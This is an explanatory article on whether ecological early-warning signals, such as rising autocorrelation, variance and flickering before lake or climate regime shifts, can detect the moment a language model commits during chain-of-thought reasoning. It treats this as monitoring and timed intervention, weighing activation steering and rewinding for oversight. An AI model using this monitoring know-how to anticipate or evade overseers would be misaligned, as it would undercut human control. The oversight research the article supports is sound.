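# Detecting tipping points in language model reasoning and timing interventions to them

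## What would count as a tipping point in a model's reasoning?

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in a system sustains itself and carries the system into a different state. Shallow lakes are the textbook example. As nutrients wash into a clear lake full of water plants, the water may look much the same for a long time, then abruptly turn cloudy with algae. Cutting the nutrients back to their earlier level often fails to clear the water. Ecologists and climate scientists have identified several statistics, called early warning signals, that tend to change before such a shift.

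A language model reasoning through a problem in text can also shift abruptly. At first, several answers are possible, but a few dozen words later almost every continuation leads to the same one. If the ecologists' signals appeared shortly before that shift, a person or an automated monitor could watch for them and step in before the model settled on a wrong answer or a harmful action.

### How a model generates text

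A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, then the model runs again on the longer text. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a chance early choice can shape everything after it.

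The sampling temperature T controls how much accident there is. The program divides each score z by T before it applies softmax, so that token j gets the probability

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at temperature T = 1, 0.98 at T = 0.5 and 0.73 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the top token.

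A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model generates before its final answer. Each step becomes input for the steps after it, so one step can decide the answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the current British head of state. The model answers Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024.

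A language model turns input text into output probabilities through a series of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called its hidden activations, which each layer updates and passes to the next. The model computes the scores for the next token from the last layer's activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate some quantity from the activations, and they can also overwrite the activations while the model runs.

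One quantity needs no probe. Next-token entropy measures how evenly the model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

- Two tokens at 0.5 each: H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) ≈ 0.69.
- Two tokens at 0.98 and 0.02: H = −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) ≈ 0.10.

Most tokens in a chain of thought are close to certain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, generated on competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. High-entropy tokens tended to be words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while low-entropy tokens tended to be word endings and fragments of formulas.

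Bigelow and colleagues define a forking token as one whose choice abruptly changes which outcome the text is likely to reach. Wang and colleagues use the term for high-entropy tokens, which fits less well because entropy only measures uncertainty about the next token. A model can be quite unsure whether to write "so" or "thus" even when the answer is not in doubt. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a planning function.

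### A ball in a landscape with two valleys

The usual picture of a tipping point is a ball on hilly ground. The ball's position represents the system's current state. The bottom of a valley is a stable state because the ball returns there after a small push. A valley's basin of attraction is the set of all positions from which the ball, left alone, rolls to the bottom of that valley. The ridge between two valleys is the border between their basins. A regime shift is a lasting move from one stable state to another, as when a clear lake becomes turbid.

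The ball can change valleys because the ground changes. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes how a slow change in outside conditions shrinks one valley until, at a critical value, its stable state disappears and the ball rolls into the other. That critical value is a bifurcation, a point at which a tiny change in conditions alters which stable states exist. As conditions approach it, the ball recovers more and more slowly from small pushes. The best-known warning signals detect this critical slowing down.

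A system can also tip while its underlying conditions stay the same, if one random push is strong enough to move it into a different stable state. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, list this noise-induced tipping among the shifts that can happen without any slowing down beforehand. This poses a problem for text generation, since sampling gives the system a random push at every token.

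### The same picture for generated text

A language model's outcome distribution corresponds to the ball's position. It consists of the probabilities of the possible final answers or behaviours, given the text generated so far. To estimate it at some token, researchers stop the text there, have the model finish it many times, and count how often each ending occurs. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one full analysis, with branches at every token of a single response, takes millions of generated tokens, so much of the research relies on proxies that need less computation.

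Commitment corresponds to settling in a valley. It is the point after which the outcome distribution stays concentrated on one outcome unless something intervenes.

In an invented example, a lamp costs 60 dollars after a 20% discount, and the model has to find the original price. The right answer is 75 dollars, which is 60 divided by 0.8. The tempting wrong answer is 72 dollars, which comes from adding 20% of 60 to the sale price.

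| Text so far | Ends in 75 | Ends in 72 | Ends in something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "The sale price is 60 after 20% off, so we" | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| "… so we add" | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| "… so we add 20% of 60, which is 12, and get 72." | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

After "so we", the model is about equally likely to reach 75 or not. Suppose the next token is "add" with probability 0.48 and "divide" with probability 0.52, and that 75 follows in 7% of continuations after "add" and 93% after "divide". The 0.52 in the second row is then the average of the two branches, 0.48 × 0.07 + 0.52 × 0.93. Sampling the next token changes the probability of 75 to either 0.07 or 0.93. "Add" is the forking token, and if the probability stays near 0.07 in the later rows, it is also where the model commits. The arithmetic that follows looks like reasoning toward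 an answer, but the probability of 75 hardly changes after "add".

Real traces can look much like this. In one that Bigelow and colleagues recorded from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the right answer to a trivia question remained the most likely until the 34th token, where the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer.

Under this definition, a model has committed to an answer only if the answer stays the same from then on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies this strictly in tests on arithmetic, where a correct early answer does not count as commitment if any later check gives a wrong one. Models in those tests could often give the right answer straight from the question, but they became less able to do so partway through their own reasoning and reached a stable answer only near the end. A model can also commit to a wrong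 answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found traces in which a model's preference stabilised on an incorrect verdict well before the verdict appeared in the text.

This is still only an analogy. A restoring force pulls a ball in a valley back after a small push, but probabilities that end up near 0 and 1 do not prove that a similar force acts on the model's reasoning.

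### How final is a commitment?

The definition of a tipping point in Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on such thresholds in nature and society, explicitly allows for reversible ones, though people often describe tipping points as irreversible. The report's glossary, by Abrams, Lenton and colleagues, counts a change as irreversible even if the system recovers, as long as recovery takes significantly longer than the change did.

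Irreversibility is also a matter of degree in generated text, partly because models can backtrack. If the lamp trace had continued with "Check: 20% off 72 is 57.60, not 60", most continuations would probably have turned back toward 75. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when errors were planted in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, it explicitly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases on grade-school problems and 81.9% on a harder set. So a wrong step does not by itself commit the model to a wrong answer. If four in five traces recover from an error, the outcome distribution just after the error still favours the right answer.

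Text that reads like rechecking is weak evidence that the answer is still open. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often kept hedging and verifying long after the answer had stabilised, with almost no effect on it. In one test on hard competition problems, they altered a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning. The answer changed in 39% of runs when the altered numbers were in the text up to the point of commitment, and in 5% when they came after it.

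*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) finds that models acting as agents settle on an action gradually. The chance that the preferred action changes by the next measured point falls from 0.133 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.019 in the last tenth, but never reaches zero. Identifying a single moment of commitment therefore requires choosing a threshold, such as a probability that stays above 0.8 from then on, and a different threshold gives a different moment.

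The second reason applies to a model but not to a lake, because an overseer can delete everything after "so we" and have the model continue from there. With the model and its settings fixed, the probabilities at any token depend only on the text before it, so deleting the later text restores them exactly. An overseer can also edit the text. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models seldom corrected their own errors but abandoned wrong paths when someone else inserted an expression of uncertainty into their reasoning. Neither remedy helps once an agent has acted on its conclusion, for example by sending the email.

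### Steering, and two separate claims

An overseer can change the model's activations as well as its text. Activation steering usually means adding a fixed vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations h at some layer, so that the rest of the model computes with h + αv. The vector v is often a difference of averages. For the lamp problem, the overseer would collect activations from many traces that end in 75 and many that end in 72, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first.

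Uniform steering applies the same intervention at every generated token, or at every eligible boundary such as the end of a sentence, regardless of the model's state. A timed intervention happens only at moments selected by a signal or a rule about position. In the landscape picture, timing might help because a light push is enough near the ridge, while even a hard one may fail at the bottom of a valley. Zur and colleagues found steering most effective before the model had committed, though they looked at only four examples in one small model. Steering can also damage a model's other abilities, which is a reason to use less of it. Any comparison of uniform and timed steering has to account for the dose, which is the strength multiplied by the number of places where it is applied. For example, strength 1 at 400 tokens is a dose of 400, and strength 4 at 10 tokens is a dose of 40.

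Two claims need testing here, and they are easy to run together.

- **Detection.** Some statistic, computed from what the model has produced so far, changes reliably before commitment, and early enough to be of use.
- **Benefit from timing.** Intervening at the selected moments works better than applying the same steering throughout.

Detecting a state in a model's activations does not by itself give control over it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Google model about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe on the activations perfectly distinguished questions about real places from questions about invented ones. The difference between the two groups' average activations also separated them perfectly, but when the researchers steered along it, the model refused less often and made up more answers. Whether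 detection brings control depends on the behaviour. For a simpler one, wrapping output in code formatting, a single direction both detected the behaviour and switched it off every time.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report that steering along a probe's direction corrected none of seven models' wrong answers to trivia questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probes were mediocre, the researchers steered at only one layer and position, and steering cannot supply a fact that a model never learned. Zhang and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, because they steered the same preference whose stabilisation they had measured. Steering shifted the preference but did not reliably change the final answer.

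A warning may also come too late to act on. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, argue that averting an ecological regime shift also depends on institutions that respond quickly to the warning. In generated text, the lead time, meaning the number of tokens or steps between the warning and the commitment, may be close to zero. If the signal first appears at the word "add", rewinding is the only easy remedy.

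A timed intervention can also work without a detector. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes only that token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to general abilities. To be worth using, a detector therefore has to outperform both uniform steering and a fixed rule such as "steer at the start", at the same dose.

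## Why do autocorrelation, variance and flickering rise before a regime shift?

Autocorrelation and variance measure critical slowing down indirectly, by reflecting a system's slower recovery from ordinary fluctuations. Researchers studying a lake, for example, don't have to disturb it or wait for a storm and then time how long the water takes to clear. Flickering has a different cause and requires different conditions.

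### Recovery near a fold

The standard model of a tipping point is the fold bifurcation, in which a stable state and an unstable one meet and disappear. Its simplest equation is

dx/dt = m − x²

where x is the state of the system and m is the outside condition that slowly changes. While m is positive, x has two resting points, √m and −√m. Above √m the state falls and just below it the state rises, so √m is the bottom of a valley. Below −√m the state falls without limit, so −√m is the ridge. As m shrinks, the valley bottom and the ridge move toward each other. They meet at m = 0, and after that x falls wherever it starts.

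To find the speed of recovery, push the system a small distance y away from the valley bottom, so that x = √m + y. Then

dy/dt = m − (√m + y)² = −2√m·y − y²

For a small push, y² is negligible, which leaves dy/dt = −ky, where k = 2√m is the recovery rate. The disturbance then shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt). Recovery slows as m falls, which is called critical slowing down. After one unit of time, 37% of a disturbance is left at m = 0.25, where k is 1, and 90% is left at m = 0.0025, where k is 0.1.

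Because the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of m, much of the slowing comes late. If m falls steadily from 0.25 to zero, the system still recovers at half its original rate three-quarters of the way through. But Scheffer and colleagues report that in a variety of models the slowing typically starts far from the threshold and proceeds smoothly.

### From slow recovery to autocorrelation and variance

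Real systems receive small random pushes all the time. Suppose the pushes have a constant strength s, and someone measures the state at regular intervals of length Δt. Each new deviation from the valley bottom is then what is left of the previous one plus some fresh noise:

next deviation = a × current deviation + new noise, with a = e^(−kΔt)

The new noise is unrelated to the current deviation, so the correlation between neighbouring measurements is a. The slower the recovery, the more each measurement resembles the one before it.

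The variance V follows from a balance. Over a very short time Δt, recovery shrinks every deviation by a fraction kΔt, which lowers the variance by about 2kV·Δt. The random pushes add s²·Δt. The two cancel when 2kV = s², so

V = s²/(2k)

With slow recovery, old pushes are still present when new ones arrive, and they pile up.

| | Far from the fold (m = 0.25) | Near the fold (m = 0.0025) |
|---|---|---|
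| Recovery rate k | 1 | 0.1 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation, Δt = 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Variance | 0.5 s² | 5 s² |
| Distance from valley bottom to ridge | 1 | 0.1 |

Scheffer and colleagues show the same pattern in a simulated population under harvesting. When they raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, just short of collapse, the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091.

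How much the autocorrelation rises depends on the interval between measurements. With Δt = 10, the autocorrelation in the table would go from almost zero to 0.37. With Δt = 0.01, it would go from 0.990 to 0.999, which is hard to see in noisy data. The interval has to be short enough to catch the recovery, but if it is far shorter than the recovery time, neighbouring measurements are nearly identical whether or not the system is near a shift.

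### Measuring the trend

In practice, researchers don't know m or k and have only a series of measurements. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out the usual procedure and tested it on simulated data, where they knew the answer. They modelled a plant population under grazing and raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps. The population collapsed at about step 970. They then analysed the data as follows.

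1. They kept only the data from before the collapse and subtracted a smoothed version of the series. This is detrending. A slow drift in the average makes neighbouring points alike, which inflates the autocorrelation even if recovery has not slowed at all.
2. They computed the autocorrelation and standard deviation in a rolling window of 485 points, half the length of the series, moving it forward one step at a time.
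3. They measured the trend in each statistic with Kendall's τ. This takes every pair of windows and subtracts the share of pairs in which the later value is lower from the share in which it is higher. A statistic that only ever rises scores 1, and one with no trend scores about 0.
4. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 surrogate series. These were artificial series with the same general correlation structure as the detrended data but with no approaching transition.

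The surrogates are necessary because neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points. Their values therefore tend to drift up or down together, and a long drift can produce a high τ by chance. An ordinary significance test assumes the windows are independent, so it would greatly overstate the significance of the trend.

Autocorrelation had a strong upward trend, with a τ of 0.94 that at most one surrogate in a thousand matched. The evidence for a trend in standard deviation was weaker, since about 7% of surrogates had one as strong. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that in theory should also change as the ridge comes closer, did no better than chance. These results come from a clean simulation that was approaching a fold, with hundreds of points in each window.

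The analyst has to judge how much to smooth the data. If the smoothing follows the data too closely, it removes the fluctuations that carry the signal, and Dakos and colleagues found that the trend in the standard deviation could even turn negative. They recommend repeating the analysis over a range of window lengths and degrees of smoothing. They also knew where to cut the series, which someone watching a live system does not know.

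### How many measurements does this take?

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give 30 to 50 measurements per window as a minimum for estimating autocorrelation or variance. What that buys depends on the size of the change. An autocorrelation a estimated from n points has a standard error of roughly

√((1 − a²)/n)

For n = 50, the standard error is 0.13 when a is 0.37 and 0.06 when a is 0.90. Two separate windows of 50 points would therefore show the full rise in the table clearly. But a useful warning has to come earlier, when the rise is smaller. A rise from 0.37 to 0.50, for example, is no larger than the standard error of the first estimate. Each window would need about 380 points for that difference to be twice its own standard error.

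Variance also becomes harder to estimate as the system approaches the threshold, because neighbouring measurements grow more alike and each one adds less information. At an autocorrelation of 0.90, 50 measurements give only as much information about the variance as about five independent ones, and the estimate is uncertain by some 60%, compared with 23% at an autocorrelation of 0.37.

### Flickering

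The equation used so far has only one valley, so a system that leaves it never comes back. Flickering means repeated jumps between two alternative states, which requires two valleys. A model that Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, use for their simulations has them:

dx/dt = x − x³/3 − c

At c = 0, the system has two valleys, with stable states at about 1.73 and −1.73, separated by a ridge at zero. As c rises, the upper valley becomes shallower and vanishes at c = 2/3. With weak noise, a system in the upper valley stays there until c is close to 2/3, and recovers from disturbances more slowly as c rises. With strong noise, it crosses the ridge early, spends some time in the lower valley, and may cross back.

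How often the system crosses the ridge depends on the ridge's height above the valley it starts in. At c = 0 the ridge is 0.75 above both valley floors. At c = 0.5 it is only 0.09 above the upper valley floor but 1.80 above the lower one. The average wait before a crossing grows exponentially with this height, so at c = 0.5 the system leaves the upper valley easily and hardly ever returns. Flickering between the valleys is therefore more typical when both are still reasonably deep, which may be far from the bifurcation.

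*Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* (2012), a paper on a lake's shift to a nutrient-rich state, distinguishes critical slowing down from flickering by the size of the disturbance. Slowing down is slow recovery from small disturbances, while flickering is switching between states in response to relatively large ones. Slowing down therefore shows when noise is too weak to push the system out of its current state, whereas flickering needs noise strong enough to do so. Flickering is also detectable only if the measured quantity differs between the two states. *Flickering as an early warning signal* argues that critical slowing down stops being relevant in very noisy environments, and that one would expect indicators based on it to fail there.

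Variance does rise when flickering begins, but this rise comes from the jumps between the two states. If the states lie a distance d apart and the system spends a fraction p of its time in the new one, the jumps add p(1 − p)d² to the variance. This is 0.25d² when the time is evenly split and 0.09d² when the system spends 90% of it in the new state, so the variance can fall as the shift completes. Dakos and colleagues saw this in a second simulation with stronger noise, where the standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 of 10,000 and then declined. The autocorrelation was close to 1 throughout and rose only slightly.

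Variance is also a poor way to recognise flickering. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) simulated six systems under two conditions. In one, the system flickered on its way to a tipping point. In the other, conditions stayed fixed except for a temporary increase in noise. In most of the six systems, rolling variance distinguished the two no better than chance. A neural network trained on artificial series of at least 5,000 steps did much better, but it missed the flickering in two records of dormouse body temperature.

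Dakos and colleagues point out that detecting flickering is not, strictly speaking, an early warning, because the system has already changed state several times. It can still reveal that a second state exists before the system settles there permanently.

### Three ways to tip

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) adds a third kind of tipping to those caused by bifurcation and noise. It depends on how fast conditions change.

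| Kind of tipping | What happens | Recovery rate beforehand | Do autocorrelation and variance give warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation-induced | The valley disappears | Falls to zero | Yes, if conditions change slowly |
| Noise-induced | A random push carries the system over the ridge | Need not change | No, though stronger noise raises the variance |
| Rate-induced | The valley moves faster than the system can follow | Need not change | Usually not |

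The fold equation shows how noise-induced tipping can go unnoticed. If m is held at 0.25, the recovery rate k stays at 1 and the ridge is 1/6 higher than the valley floor. A standard approximation puts the average time before the system escapes at (2π/k)·e^(2B/s²), where B is that height and s is the noise strength. The average wait is about 26,000 units of time at a noise strength of 0.2, and about 250 at 0.3. The risk of escape has grown about a hundredfold, but the autocorrelation is still about 0.37. The variance more than doubles, from 0.02 to 0.045, but only because the noise is stronger. An observer who took this for critical slowing down would correctly infer that the risk had risen but would misidentify the cause. If the noise were constant, there would be no trend before the escape. Ashwin and colleagues call noise-induced tipping intrinsically unpredictable.

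For rate-induced tipping, let the whole landscape slide along at speed v, so that the equation becomes dx/dt = m − (x − vt)². Let y = x − vt be the position relative to the moving landscape. Then

dy/dt = (m − v) − y²

This is the original fold with m − v in place of m. At m = 0.25 and a speed of 0.2, the system trails behind the valley bottom but keeps up. At a speed of 0.3, the system has no resting point and the ridge overtakes it, even though the valley never changes shape. The margin between recovery and escape can be narrow. In a simple climate model that Ashwin and colleagues tested, temperature recovered when the rate of change was 0.18 per year and ran away at 0.19.

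However, if the speed rises slowly from 0.2 toward 0.25, m − v shrinks gradually and recovery slows just as it does near an ordinary fold. Ashwin and colleagues therefore expect that the usual methods may work for some cases of steady drift.

The three kinds can also occur together. Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* that an ordinary push is more likely to carry the system out of a weakening valley, so a bifurcation and noise often act together. In that case, slowing down shows that the risk has increased, but the shift can come at any time before the valley vanishes.

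Slowing down can also occur without an abrupt shift. For example, a population that obeys dx/dt = mx − x² has a stable size of m and recovers from small disturbances at rate m. If m falls from 1 to 0.1, the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90, exactly as in the fold, but the population shrinks gradually toward zero along with m. Rising autocorrelation alone therefore cannot distinguish this gradual decline from an approaching collapse.

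Autocorrelation and variance can also fall before a transition instead of rising. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which a changing condition narrows the valley and steepens its sides, so the system recovers faster and both measures drop. Anyone who does not know the landscape's shape in advance should therefore test for a trend in either direction.

### The assumptions behind the signals

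The formulas for autocorrelation and variance hold only under certain conditions, and a rise in either statistic is hard to interpret without them.

- There is a stable state, and the system stays close to it. The derivation drops the y² term, which is legitimate only for small deviations. If nothing pulls the system back, there is no recovery rate to measure.

- Outside conditions change slowly compared with the system's own recovery. Suppose m falls from 0.25 to zero in 250 units of time. The formula gives an autocorrelation of 0.90 when only 2.5 units remain, but recovery at that point takes about 10, so the fluctuations have no time to adjust and no window of useful length fits. Clarke and colleagues put the ratio of response time to forcing time at 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet under present warming, where the theory needs it to be far below 1.

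- The noise is weak. With a strength of 0.2, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.45 at k = 0.1, but the ridge is then only 0.1 away. The system would have tipped long before it reached that point, and the tenfold rise in variance would never appear.

- The noise has constant strength and no memory of its own. Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, moved the fold toward its threshold while reducing the noise from 0.2 to 0.06. The variance could fall even though the system was losing stability. Autocorrelation still rose, because the strength of the noise cancels out of its formula, but this protection is lost if successive pushes are correlated with one another. Their remedy is to estimate the restoring pull and the noise separately, which in this test took windows of 1,000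 points.

- The measured quantity responds to the part of the system that is weakening. A system with many variables can lose stability in one direction while the others stay firm. Suppose a measurement adds one-tenth of a weakening variable, whose variance rises from 0.5 to 5, to an unrelated variable with a constant variance of 1. The total variance rises by less than 5%. Choosing the direction with the largest fluctuations, as researchers often do with a method called principal component analysis, does not solve the problem. Morr and colleagues tried it on a model of ocean plankton in which the prey population was losing stability, and the method picked out the predators, which showed no slowing down.

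## How well have these warnings worked in lakes, ecosystems and the climate?

The signals have worked best in experiments on whole lakes, where researchers deliberately pushed a lake toward a shift, measured it at least daily, and compared it with an undisturbed lake nearby. They have worked much less well on records from ordinary monitoring. Climate researchers disagree about whether the signals can predict when a collapse will happen.

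### Adding predators to a lake

The first large test took place in a small lake in northern Michigan. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, set out to turn a food web dominated by small, plankton-eating fish into one dominated by largemouth bass, which eat those fish. The lake started with 39 adult bass, and the researchers added 12 more in the summer of 2008 and 30 in 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,300 young bass, which began to eat the small fish as they grew. By mid-August 2010, the lake's small fish, animal plankton and algae resembled those of a neighbouring lake that bass had dominated all along.

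The researchers tracked chlorophyll, a pigment that indicates how much algae is in the water, and each day computed statistics over the previous 28 days. Autocorrelation came close to 1 for about five weeks in the summer of 2009, and again in 2010 until late July. Variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. The neighbouring lake had the same weather, so weather is unlikely to explain the difference between the lakes.

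Carpenter and colleagues report that the warnings came more than a year before the transition was complete, but the transition was already under way when they appeared. In 2009 the bass were multiplying and the algae had begun to oscillate strongly. Anyone trying to prevent the change would have had less than a year, and the experiment did not test whether prevention was still possible.

The researchers also describe their conditions as ideal. They changed the lake slowly compared with how fast plankton respond, sampled it often, and had a comparison lake. Even so, a window of 28 daily measurements is slightly below the minimum that Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give.

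### Stopping the fertiliser when the warning came

In a later experiment, reported in *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings*, Pace and colleagues (2017) fertilised a lake to produce a bloom of cyanobacteria, microbes that can turn a lake green and sometimes toxic. They stopped fertilising when the warning statistics crossed boundaries they had chosen beforehand. Choosing them beforehand avoided a weakness of most studies, in which researchers look for a signal after they know when the shift happened.

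*Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) reports that fertilising began on 1 June 2015 at 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day and stopped on 29 June, after a total of about 84 milligrams per square metre. Two other lakes served as comparisons.

| Lake | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental lake | Fertiliser until the warning | Algal pigments fell rapidly and came to resemble those in the unfertilised lake |
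| First comparison lake | No fertiliser | No induced bloom |
| Second comparison lake | Fertiliser throughout | Large bloom |

Pace told the University of Virginia that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

The unfertilised lake shows what the season's weather would have done by itself. The continuously fertilised lake makes it likely that the experimental lake would have had a large bloom if the fertiliser had continued, although they were different lakes and the experiment had only one of each kind. These comparisons are good evidence that stopping the fertiliser worked, but much weaker evidence that the timing mattered, because the researchers did not stop fertilising any lake on a fixed date or two weeks after the warning.

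The experimenters stopped the fertiliser completely, so the lake might have recovered even if they had missed the warning. In a model that Batt and colleagues used, the lake's clear state disappears when phosphorus input rises to about 1.00 gram per square metre per year. Once the lake is turbid, it clears only if the input falls below about 0.52. Cutting the input from 1.05 to 0.90 would therefore work only before the shift, whereas cutting it to 0.30 would eventually work even afterwards, because the clear state is the only stable one at that level. Batt and colleagues think the real bloom was closer to a different kind of bifurcation, in which a steady state gives way to oscillations, but that leaves the same doubt about whether the warning was needed.

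Pace and colleagues think it is safer to keep excess nutrients out of lakes in the first place. Their experiment is the closest natural precedent for a timed intervention, but it does not show whether a timed intervention works better than a permanent one.

The same experiment also provides evidence on whether a badly chosen measurement interval could hide a rise in autocorrelation. Batt and colleagues reanalysed chlorophyll readings taken every five minutes, calculating autocorrelation at that interval and at longer ones. The difference in autocorrelation between the fertilised and unfertilised lakes grew sharply before the bloom, and the pattern was similar across time scales.

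### How often, and how early?

*Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole-lake experiments* covers six lake-years (one lake in one summer) of added nutrients, five of which had blooms. The researchers tracked the standard deviation and autocorrelation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen, and at least one indicator gave a warning before each bloom's chlorophyll peak. An earlier conference talk on the same experiments, *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017), reported a warning in all but one instance and more signals before larger blooms.

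"At least one indicator" is an easy standard to meet when there are six, from two statistics computed on each of two pigments and oxygen. If each indicator had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given summer, and the alarms were independent, at least one would go off in 47% of summers when nothing was wrong. A single lake-year without a bloom is far too little data to measure the real false-alarm rate.

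The lead time also varied, from 57 days to one. Whether it is long enough depends on how quickly someone can change whatever is driving the shift. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock studied this in a model of a lake fishery, in which either angling or building along the shoreline could cause a collapse. Managers can cut angling quickly, so they could sometimes wait until the shift had begun and still avert it. They had to act on shoreline development well before the shift, because a damaged shoreline recovers only gradually. The indicators rose strongly only once the shift had started, which was often too late.

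Biggs and colleagues therefore recommend finding critical levels of an indicator and acting when it reaches them, instead of waiting for a clear upward trend. Pace and colleagues' preset boundaries follow the same logic. Such levels are hard to set for an unstudied lake, since lakes differ in how much they normally vary.

### Records chosen because they ended in collapse

Outside experiments, most evidence comes from old records. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, examined eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past and found that fluctuations slowed before all eight. *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition*, the lake study from the previous section, found that variance rose 10 to 30 years before the lake changed. Autocorrelation fell over the same period, which fits flickering but is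 the opposite of what critical slowing down would produce.

The researchers chose these records knowing that each one ended in a shift. Such records can show how often a signal comes before a shift, but not how often it appears when no shift follows. Someone watching a live system needs to know both, especially if shifts are rare.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems whose underlying conditions never changed, so any shift was due to chance. When they selected only the runs that had shifted, autocorrelation and variance gave false alarms more often than they should have.

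This happens because a system must move away from its valley bottom before it can cross a ridge by chance. In the runs that crossed, several random pushes in a row went the same way, and the pull back toward the valley is weaker near the ridge. Just before crossing, the system therefore makes a long excursion with little recovery, which resembles slowing down. A researcher who had only those runs would conclude that the signals had predicted the shift, even though the risk had been constant. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with replicates avoid this error because researchers choose the lakes before they know what will happen.

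### Ordinary monitoring records

Gsell et al. (2016) tested four common indicators on long records from five freshwater ecosystems, each of which had gone through a sudden, lasting change with well-understood causes. They found warnings in most of the five, sometimes long before the change, but the four indicators seldom agreed. They concluded that the indicators were not yet reliable even in some of the best-monitored fresh waters, and that choosing the right quantity to measure requires knowing the mechanism in advance.

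In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested early warning indicators on plankton records from lakes around the world. Most indicators did no better than chance. Indicators that combined several species or groups did slightly better than those based on one, and a machine-learning model did poorly. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data, such as how they removed trends and seasonal cycles.

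These failures have two possible explanations. The lakes may produce the signals, but sparse and noisy data may hide them, in which case better sensors would help. Or the lakes may have changed in ways that do not produce the signals. O'Brien and colleagues found support for the second explanation, because few of the abrupt changes in their records were critical transitions of the kind the theory describes. Even within one lake, the algae and the animals that eat them often changed in different ways. So an abrupt change alone is not a good reason to expect a warning before it.

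The warnings worked much better in the lake experiments than in the monitoring records, but the experiments are less typical. Carpenter and Pace's teams knew what was driving their lakes and which quantity would respond, and they had an untreated lake for comparison. A new application without these advantages probably has a chance of success closer to that of the monitoring records.

### Can the signals date a collapse?

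The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is a system of ocean currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Many climate scientists think it could collapse if enough fresh water from rain and melting ice enters the North Atlantic. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century under current emissions, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Continuous direct measurements of the circulation go back only to 2004, so the paper used sea surface temperatures since 1870 as a stand-in.

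Their method extends the fold equation from the previous section, where the recovery rate k was 2√m, so k² = 4m. If outside conditions push m down at a steady pace, k² falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date of the collapse. In principle, variance alone can also give this date. Since V = s²/(2k), 1/V² also falls in a straight line to zero, as long as the noise strength s stays constant.

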